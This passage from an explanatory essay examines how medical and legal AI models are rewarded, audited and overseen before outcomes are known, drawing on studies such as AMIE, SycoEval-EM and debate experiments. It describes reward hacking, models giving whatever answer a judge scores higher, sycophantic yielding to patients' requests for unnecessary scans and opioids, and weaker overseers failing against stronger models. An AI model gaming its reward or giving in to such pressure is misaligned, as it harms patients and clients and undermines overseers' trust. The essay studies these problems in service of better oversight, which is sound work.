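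An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.779 on a benchmark of Chinese court cases, compared with 0.641 before training and 0.747 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Most of the improvement came from an earlier stage of training on millions of worked examples, which raised the average to 0.767. The stage with the scheduled rewards added only 0.012, and some of that may have come from the main reward. Scores for identifying the right statutes rose from 0.667 to 0.689 in this stage, while three of the other scores fell slightly.

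The schedule is a sensible safeguard against a model that produces ever more authentic citations while its answers get worse, but it depends on having test cases with known answers. Hu and colleagues could use court decisions. A developer training a model to advise on settlements would have no comparable score for detecting when a reward had stopped helping.

### Proving that a deadline is right

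Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a stricter check for law, modeled on one from mathematics. In mathematics, a language model can write a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows. For law, a language model would translate statutes into computer code, a checker would test the code, and the result would serve as the reward for training the model to translate better.

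Deadlines are their simplest example. Suppose a notice arrives in Germany on 31 January 2026 and the recipient has one month to respond. Counting starts the next day. The month would end on 31 February, which doesn't exist, so the period ends on 28 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March. Each step applies a written rule, but lawyers still get such calculations wrong. Heydari and Leowald cite a newsletter for Oregon lawyers that attributes 28% of malpractice claims to missed deadlines.

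The code treats a statute as a general rule with exceptions. If one exception applies, its result replaces the general one. If two apply and nothing ranks them, the program reports a conflict, and if no rule covers the situation it reports a gap. The checker can then confirm three things:

- Every operation makes sense, so that nobody has added a date to a sum of money.
- The rules produce exactly one result for every possible input.
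- Certain stated properties always hold, for example that a deadline never falls before the event that started it.

It tests the last of these by searching for a counterexample with a method that can prove none exists, which is a much stronger test than trying a few hundred dates.

But the checker tests only the code, so a person has to confirm that the code matches the statute. If the translation included Sundays and public holidays but left out Saturdays, the checker would still certify 28 February. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this gap and would narrow it by running the code on worked examples from legal commentaries, generating large numbers of unusual inputs, and having experts read the code beside the text of the law. All three methods rely on lawyers to know the right result. In a study they cite, GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into valid code 88.8% of the time, but only in the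 sense that the code followed the grammar of the programming language.

For this reason, their claim that the reward can't be gamed goes too far. In their scheme, a translation earns full marks if the checker accepts it and it passes the tests, even if it gets an untested exception wrong. The scheme still has an advantage over an AI judge, because a mistake in the code stays in one place, where a lawyer can find it and correct it for every later case. A formal translation of this kind has exposed an error in the software that calculates French family benefits.

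Other legal rules use words with no precise boundary, a feature the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but perhaps not toy cars. American courts deciding whether Congress may regulate an activity sometimes ask whether it is "economic in nature", along with four other questions. The checker can confirm that an argument addresses all five questions in the right order. The language model still supplies the answers, so for rules like these the checker provides about the same assurance as a good rubric.

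Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent gradually settles such questions. Once a court has decided that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast and dangerous, later courts have to treat a motor scooter the same way. This is often true, but precedent can be overturned, as in a case from one of their own footnotes. A US appeal court held that a dredge, a boat-like machine for digging up the seabed, was not a vessel, following an earlier decision that a similar platform was not one. The Supreme Court then reversed the ruling, so a checker based on the earlier precedent would have approved an answer that the Supreme Court rejected.

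The proof also can't establish the facts. If the law makes a driver liable for running a red light, a checker can confirm that a driver who ran one is liable, but a jury would still have to decide whether to believe the witness who says the light was red. Heydari and Leowald haven't yet built and tested the system, so nobody knows how well a model would learn from it even where the rules are precise.

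### What a high reward certifies

A high reward from a rubric means that an answer meets the listed criteria, as far as the judge can tell. A high score from a reward model like those in LexReward, or from a judge giving a single overall mark, means only that the model or judge rated the answer highly. A database search or a proof checker can confirm that part of the answer is true. For example, a search can confirm that a cited statute exists, and a proof checker can confirm that a deadline is 2 March if the translation into formal language is correct.

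Developers can combine rubrics with checks run by a program. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that rewarded a model by program on questions with definite answers and by rubric on open-ended ones. In that study, using both rewards worked better than using either alone. For the settlement letter, a developer might give no reward if a citation is false or the arithmetic is wrong, and use the rubric to score the letters that pass.

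The two lawyers' letters would both pass, because their arithmetic is correct, and would tie on the rubric as before. The developer could ask an AI judge whether 60% or 40% is the better estimate, and the model would learn to give whichever figure the judge scored higher.

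## Overseeing medical and legal AI before outcomes are known

Before relying on the trained model, a developer might ask experienced lawyers to check its letters to the client. If lawyers who think like these reviewers taught the AI judge what a good estimate of her chances looks like, the reviewers will probably approve the letters, whatever her real chance of winning.

### When the reward and the test share an error

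Expert approval is a weak test of a model that developers have trained to win expert approval. When one expert makes a mistake, others tend to disagree, but a mistake they all make distorts the training reward and the test in the same way. Before CAST showed that some antiarrhythmic drugs increased deaths among heart attack survivors, a new panel of cardiologists would have approved a model's advice to prescribe them, and a larger panel would only have made the developer more confident.

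Something similar can happen even if nobody trains the model on experts' grades. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports a test of AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot from Google, against 21 primary care physicians in 100 simulated cases. AMIE consulted clinical guidelines, and the researchers designed the cases to reflect guidelines. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning to be no worse than the physicians'. This is good evidence that AMIE can apply guidelines, but if a guideline was wrong, following it would probably still have improved AMIE's score.

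Models also seem to learn doctors' less careful habits. In a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described in *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), six models answered 225 scenarios based on Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments. They recommended unnecessary care in 5.4% of responses overall. But the rate was 28.3% for heart tracings in low-risk patients and 42.8% for ultrasound scans of small thyroid nodules, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*. Dean Ariel, one of the researchers, said the models erred mainly where doctors themselves hesitate.

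Two American medical societies disagree about scanning thyroid nodules smaller than 1 cm, so reviewers from one society might approve an answer that reviewers from the other would call a mistake. On the same disputed cases, one model recommended the unnecessary test less than 10% of the time and another recommended it 80% of the time. Comparing models can therefore show that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

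### Error or insight

Reviewers with more expertise than a model can oversee it fairly easily, because most of its disagreements with them will be mistakes. If the model may be better than they are, a disagreement could also mean that its answer reflects something they missed.

Suppose each case has two possible answers, one of them right, and the model and the reviewer make mistakes independently. If the model is right with probability a and the reviewer with probability b, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

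a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The table uses 87% for the reviewer, the rough estimate for a HealthBench physician if every case has one right answer.

| Model's accuracy | How often they disagree | Model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 26% |
| 87% | 23% | 50% |
| 95% | 17% | 74% |

If the reviewer overrules the model whenever they disagree, the final answers will always be her own, so they will be right 87% of the time in all three rows. This protects patients from the weakest model's mistakes, but it also discards the strongest model's correct answers when the reviewer is wrong.

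She can't tell from the rate of disagreement which model she has. A model that was right only 87% of the time could also disagree with her in 17% of cases, if it shared a little over a third of her mistakes.

The same model may also be better than its reviewers at one task and worse at another. *AI Outperforms ER Doctors in Diagnostic Cases, Study Points to Collaborative Care* (Meyer, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a model matched or exceeded physicians on diagnosis, triage and next steps, using real emergency department data. But *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which ChatGPT Health told people to seek care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of emergency cases. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that even the best of 31 models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases. These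 studies used different models and cases, so their results are compatible, but they give a hospital little reason to assume that a model that diagnoses well will also triage safely.

### How the professions judge conduct

Courts and professional bodies have long had to judge advice without relying on how it turned out. A patient's death doesn't by itself make her doctor negligent. The court asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done with the same information. Courts judge lawyers in much the same way, so a client who sues over a lost claim has to prove negligence as well as loss.

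Under the traditional English test, from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept what he did. This allows for reasonable disagreement, since two surgeons can give opposite advice and both meet the standard. But it also protects doctors who make the same mistake as their peers. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted practice has to withstand logical analysis.

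In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors didn't routinely test people under 40 for the disease because it is rare at that age. The Supreme Court of Washington State still held her doctors negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless. Judges can therefore reject a whole profession's practice, but they need some independent reason to think it wrong.

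Peer review applies similar standards before anyone sues. In England and Wales, experienced practitioners read samples of a firm's files for the Legal Aid Agency and grade the work on a five-point scale from excellence to failure. The reviewers don't need to know whether the client would have won to assess whether the lawyer found the relevant facts and gave sound advice.

Much of this applies to an AI system. A reviewer can check whether a model asked about the patient's kidneys before suggesting a drug, or told the client that the driver's insurance pays at most $100,000. She may find this easier than reviewing a colleague, because the transcript contains everything the model wrote.

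It is harder to generalise from a few files when the work is a model's rather than a solicitor's. Someone who has read ten of a solicitor's letters can reasonably guess how he handles similar matters, partly because solicitors share the same training and examinations. A model may handle nine cases expertly and fail on a tenth that a person would find no harder.

The human supervisor may also be less independent than she appears. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability in healthcare, argues that opaque AI systems could encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors act mainly to avoid lawsuits. Doctors would then have an incentive to follow the system's advice whether or not it was accurate. If most doctors did so, following the advice could become the common practice against which courts judge doctors, making it even riskier to depart from it.

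### A doctor watching every conversation

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested AMIE on real patients under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent primary care appointment, and 98 attended the appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched each chat live, ready to stop it if the patient asked or if she saw a risk of harm or serious distress.

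No supervisor stopped a chat. The preprint mentions three times when a supervisor commented to the patient, once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the version in *The Lancet*, reports one false statement by the model and five clarifications. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, one treating clinician rated the chat somewhat harmful, fearing that a mention of lymphoma might have caused anxiety.

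How reassuring is a record of no stops in 100 chats? If each chat has a probability p of needing one, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the true rate could be as high as three in 100. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 chats without a stop. Clinic staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so the study couldn't test some of the situations in which a chatbot might do the most harm. Patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have affected what they wrote.

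A supervisor can notice distress or a plainly dangerous suggestion, but she is unlikely to notice a mistake she would have made herself or harm that appears months later. Because every patient used AMIE, the study can't show whether they did better than they would have without it. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in preparing for 33 of 44 visits, but they were judging their preparation, not how patients fared.

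In the study, researchers checked diagnoses and management plans differently. For diagnoses, three physicians reviewed each patient's chart eight weeks later to decide what the illness had been. The researchers didn't show AMIE's management plans to patients or their doctors, so nobody could observe what would have happened if patients had followed them. Instead, physicians rated AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans. They found no significant difference in appropriateness or safety, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

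Live supervision also uses up the physician time that a chatbot might save. Brodeur and colleagues describe a lighter arrangement at Alan Health, where a physician must rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes. Lighter supervision takes less time, but the patient may read a bad reply before anyone corrects it.

### Blinded audits

A cheaper alternative is to review a sample of cases afterwards. The reviewers shouldn't know how the patient fared, since a bad outcome makes people judge the same care more harshly, or whether the advice came from a person or a model. Brodeur and colleagues took considerable trouble over this second kind of blinding:

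1. They used a language model to put AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans into the same format.
2. They cut the longer list of possible diagnoses to the length of the shorter one.
3. Three physicians rated each case independently, and the researchers used the median rating.
4. The raters could also guess which answer came from AMIE.

The raters guessed which answer was AMIE's in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right, or 59% of all cases. The blinding helped, but the raters could still often tell which answer was AMIE's. Cutting the lists may also have changed the result, because AMIE's were usually longer. The diagnoses that were cut could have been padding or among AMIE's best suggestions.

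An audit's results also depend on who chooses the cases. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) describes a comparison in which physicians rated OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for clinicians, above three general language models on accuracy and other measures. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, more than 600 in all. They came from its users, so they may well have been realistic, but a hospital considering the tool should want a random sample of questions from its own staff.

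Random sampling alone can miss rare dangers. Suppose a model gives advice in 100,000 cases. A hospital audits all 500 in which the model told someone with chest pain to stay at home, plus 500 chosen randomly from the other 99,500. The auditors find ten serious errors in the first group and five in the second. The error rate is twice as high in the chest pain cases, but the five errors in the random sample imply about 995 across the other 99,500 cases. Auditing only the chest pain cases would therefore have missed nearly all the errors.

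Audits are probably the most practical routine check on a medical or legal model, particularly if reviewers write their own plan before they see the model's. Audits can catch omissions, invented facts and dangerous advice within days. But the auditors belong to the same profession whose approval was the reward in the model's training, so hiding whether a person or the model wrote a plan won't help them find errors they share with the model.

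### Forecasts recorded in advance

A model can also state what it expects to happen, with a probability, before anyone knows the answer. One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the client with the $80,000 offer goes to trial and wins, the lawyer who said 60% scores 0.16 and the one who said 40% scores 0.36. If she loses, the scores are reversed.

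When the true chance is 60%, the first lawyer's score averages 0.24 and the second's 0.28. No other forecast would average less than 0.24, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating. But the difference is small compared with the luck in any one verdict. By the calculation used for the trials, it would take about 190 comparable verdicts to show reliably that the first lawyer was the better forecaster. (The earlier figure of 47 was lower because it assumed that one of the two lawyers had exactly the right figure.)

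Developers can check forecasts of nearer events sooner. The model could predict whether the insurer will raise its offer within 30 days, or whether a patient will return with the same symptoms within two weeks. If these forecasts are badly wrong, developers have good reason to doubt the model's longer-term ones. The advice still needs checking even when the forecasts are right, because a model can accurately predict the insurer's next offer and misjudge whether the client should accept it.

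AMIE's lists of diagnoses were forecasts of this kind, because the researchers saved them before the appointment. The eventual diagnosis was first on the list for 56% of patients, among the first three for 75% and among the first seven for 90%. But AMIE's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, so a supervisor couldn't have used it to decide which cases to check.

For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. Many of their doctors had read AMIE's suggestions before the visit, and some may have adopted them. The physicians who reviewed the charts didn't see AMIE's output, but they read what those doctors had written, so the model could have influenced the answers used to grade it.

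### Registries that follow people for years

A registry records the same facts about everyone who receives a treatment and follows them over time. Joint replacement registries are a well-known success. In 2010, the manufacturer DePuy recalled its ASR hip implants after the National Joint Registry of England and Wales found that about one in eight needed replacing within five years. Surgeons who had each put in only a few could easily have blamed the failures on bad luck.

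A registry for AI advice would need to record what the model recommended, the model's version, what the doctor and patient decided, and why. The version matters because even during the small Boston study, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one after 50 conversations. The registry should also include the patient's aims, because otherwise a man's choice of monitoring to protect his continence would count as a failure if his cancer spread.

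Hip implants suit a registry unusually well because every implant has a manufacturer and second operations are easy to count. Advice is harder to trace, since a doctor may follow only part of it, and patients who follow it may differ from those who don't. A registry could probably reveal a large, unexpected harm, but small differences between treatments would still be subject to confounding by indication.

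A legal registry would also need a way to collect confidential information. Clients could agree to let an independent body record the advice, offers and final settlement in their cases and publish only totals. This would fill some of the largest gaps in court records, although clients with something to hide would be less likely to agree.

### Counting tests and referrals

A hospital can find out what a model leads doctors to order without waiting years. In a 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, described in TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*, researchers gave 20 general-purpose language models 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits. They priced the models' and the physicians' care plans at Medicare rates. The models' plans averaged $314 a visit, 3.2 times the physicians' average of $97.

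Tests accounted for about half of the difference, costing $176 a visit under the models' plans and $71 under the physicians'. In the 66.5% of cases where physicians ordered no tests, the models recommended them 45% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Referrals to specialists accounted for most of the rest, and the totals excluded drug costs, according to Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?*. Even when the researchers told the models to be extremely frugal, the recommended care cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians' plans.

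The extra care wasn't necessarily wasteful. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed clinical guidelines and included care that the physician had omitted. The physicians had seen the patients, while the models had only the notes, and a doctor may order nothing because a patient looks well without writing down that reason. The costs were also estimates for recommendations on paper, not amounts billed.

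Nor do all models order more. *MedAction* (2026) priced the tests that three models ordered in 100 difficult diagnostic cases.

| Model | Average cost per case | Correct diagnoses | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before training | $841 | 46% | $1,827 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | $1,162 | 62% | $1,875 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after MedAction's training | $1,011 | 70% | $1,444 |

The last column divides the cost by the share of correct diagnoses. Training made the model more expensive per case but cheaper per correct diagnosis. A developer who compared only total costs would have preferred the untrained model, which was wrong more than half the time.

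Counts are most useful for harms that nobody would notice otherwise. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed models for unnecessary care. The models gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans and 27.2% of requests for opioids. Opioids can do obvious harm quickly, whereas an unnecessary scan may cause a cancer decades later or lead to pointless follow-up tests. A hospital can't wait for the cancers, but it can see within weeks that doctors are ordering more scans. It should then ask physicians to review a sample of the additional scans. Rewarding a model for low costs during training would invite reward hacking, because the cheapest plan is to do nothing.

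### Releasing a system in stages

A hospital group could give a model to a random half of its clinics and to the rest six months later. Until then, the clinics without the model would provide the comparison that the Boston study lacked. Google Research has since announced a larger randomised trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

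Early counts and staged release work well together. Suppose doctors order tests in 33.5% of visits without the model, as in the cost study, and 40% with it. The formula for comparing two rates gives

n = 7.84 × (0.335 × 0.665 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.065² ≈ 860

visits in each group, before allowing for similarities among one doctor's patients. That is far fewer than the 10,800 needed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the first stage of a release could show that a model had changed doctors' behaviour long before it showed whether patients were better off.

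Clinics that wait to adopt a model also provide a comparison group. If every doctor adopts the same model at once, hospitals will have no similar patients treated without it. A hospital group that wants this comparison therefore has to plan for it before the release.

Legal advice needs a different design, because insurers would hardly notice if only a few clients in each city used a model. Releasing the model to whole cities or regions would give local insurers and landlords reason to respond. But there would be far fewer regions than clients to compare, and a large insurer might change its policy everywhere, including in regions still waiting for the model.

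### Help from critics and debaters

Reviewers may also be able to oversee a stronger model with help from other models. A critic model can point out possible flaws in an answer. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that a judge who couldn't find the right answer alone could recognise which argument survived criticism.

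This could help with the client's letter. If one model recommends refusing the $80,000, its opponent has a reason to mention the $100,000 insurance limit. Without waiting for a verdict, the judge learns a fact she might never have thought to ask about.

In the best-known early experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to real disputes by using claims about COVID-19 on which people hold strong opinions. People judged the claims about 10% more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single model.

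But the help may become less effective as models get stronger. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a weaker system would successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. With that advantage, the stronger side would normally win about ten games in eleven. The estimated oversight success rate was about 52% for debate and 9% to 14% for three other oversight games, and it fell further as the gap grew.

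All these results depend on knowing which side was right. Khan and colleagues could calculate an accuracy of 88% only because the stories contained the answers. Critics of medical answers have mostly faced similar tests. Farrow and colleagues, for example, could count the errors their evidence search caught because they had planted them. Without planted errors, a reviewer would have to decide for herself which warnings to believe.

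The experiments therefore leave the hardest part of clinical and legal advice untested. If both debaters learned the same mistaken belief from the medical literature, neither has much reason to challenge it. The patient has to decide whether continence matters more than a lower risk of spread, and a persuasive debater might change his mind without correcting any mistake. When two models argue over whether the client has a 60% or a 40% chance, the judge's choice may depend mostly on which one argues better.

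Researchers could use historical cases to test for shared errors. They could train models only on text written before CAST, have them debate whether to prescribe flecainide after a heart attack, and see whether the debate made judges more doubtful than cardiologists were at the time. A few such cases couldn't establish that debate works in general, but they would include questions that experts got wrong and whose answers later became known.

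### Whether good process is enough

Hospitals let new doctors treat patients without first running a trial to show that those patients live longer. The doctors pass examinations, work under supervision and remain subject to peer review. Someone who thinks process evidence is enough could fairly ask why hospitals should have to wait 15 years for outcomes before using a model that does as well on all of these. If the model is better than the care people now receive, delay also harms patients. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues think in a 2026 *JAMA* article that AI working alone will probably soon outperform both physicians and physicians assisted by AI at five cognitive tasks.

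Clinicians already use AI widely without evidence of its effect on outcomes. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The study did not examine the effect on patients, but it found that clinicians often used the tool for questions outside their own specialty, where they are less able to recognise a bad answer.

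Scale is the best argument for holding a model to a higher standard than a new doctor. A new doctor with one mistaken belief may harm a few patients before a colleague notices, and her colleagues probably have different mistaken beliefs. Clinicians in the Harvard study submitted 270 million queries, about 140 million of them on clinical decisions. If a tool gave harmful advice on one in every 10,000 of those decisions, it would do so 14,000 times. Auditors would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, and they would not recognize it if they shared the mistake.

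An error can be corrected faster in a model than among doctors, though. A developer who discovers one can fix it for every user at once, whereas thousands of doctors may take years to abandon a familiar drug. But someone has to discover the error first, and if the whole profession shares it, discovering it will usually require evidence about what happened to patients.

Process evidence is enough for tasks where someone has already tested the standard and mistakes show up quickly. A model that calculates appeal deadlines or checks doses against kidney function needs careful audits, but it doesn't need a 15-year trial. The case for outcome evidence is much stronger when a model recommends treatments that most doctors wouldn't, or steers large numbers of people towards the same choice. A hospital could reasonably let a model explain surgery and monitoring to a man with prostate cancer once audits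 showed that it did so accurately and asked what mattered to him. If the model began advising most men like him to avoid surgery, the hospital should keep a comparison group and follow the men for years, even if every urologist on its review panel agreed with the advice.
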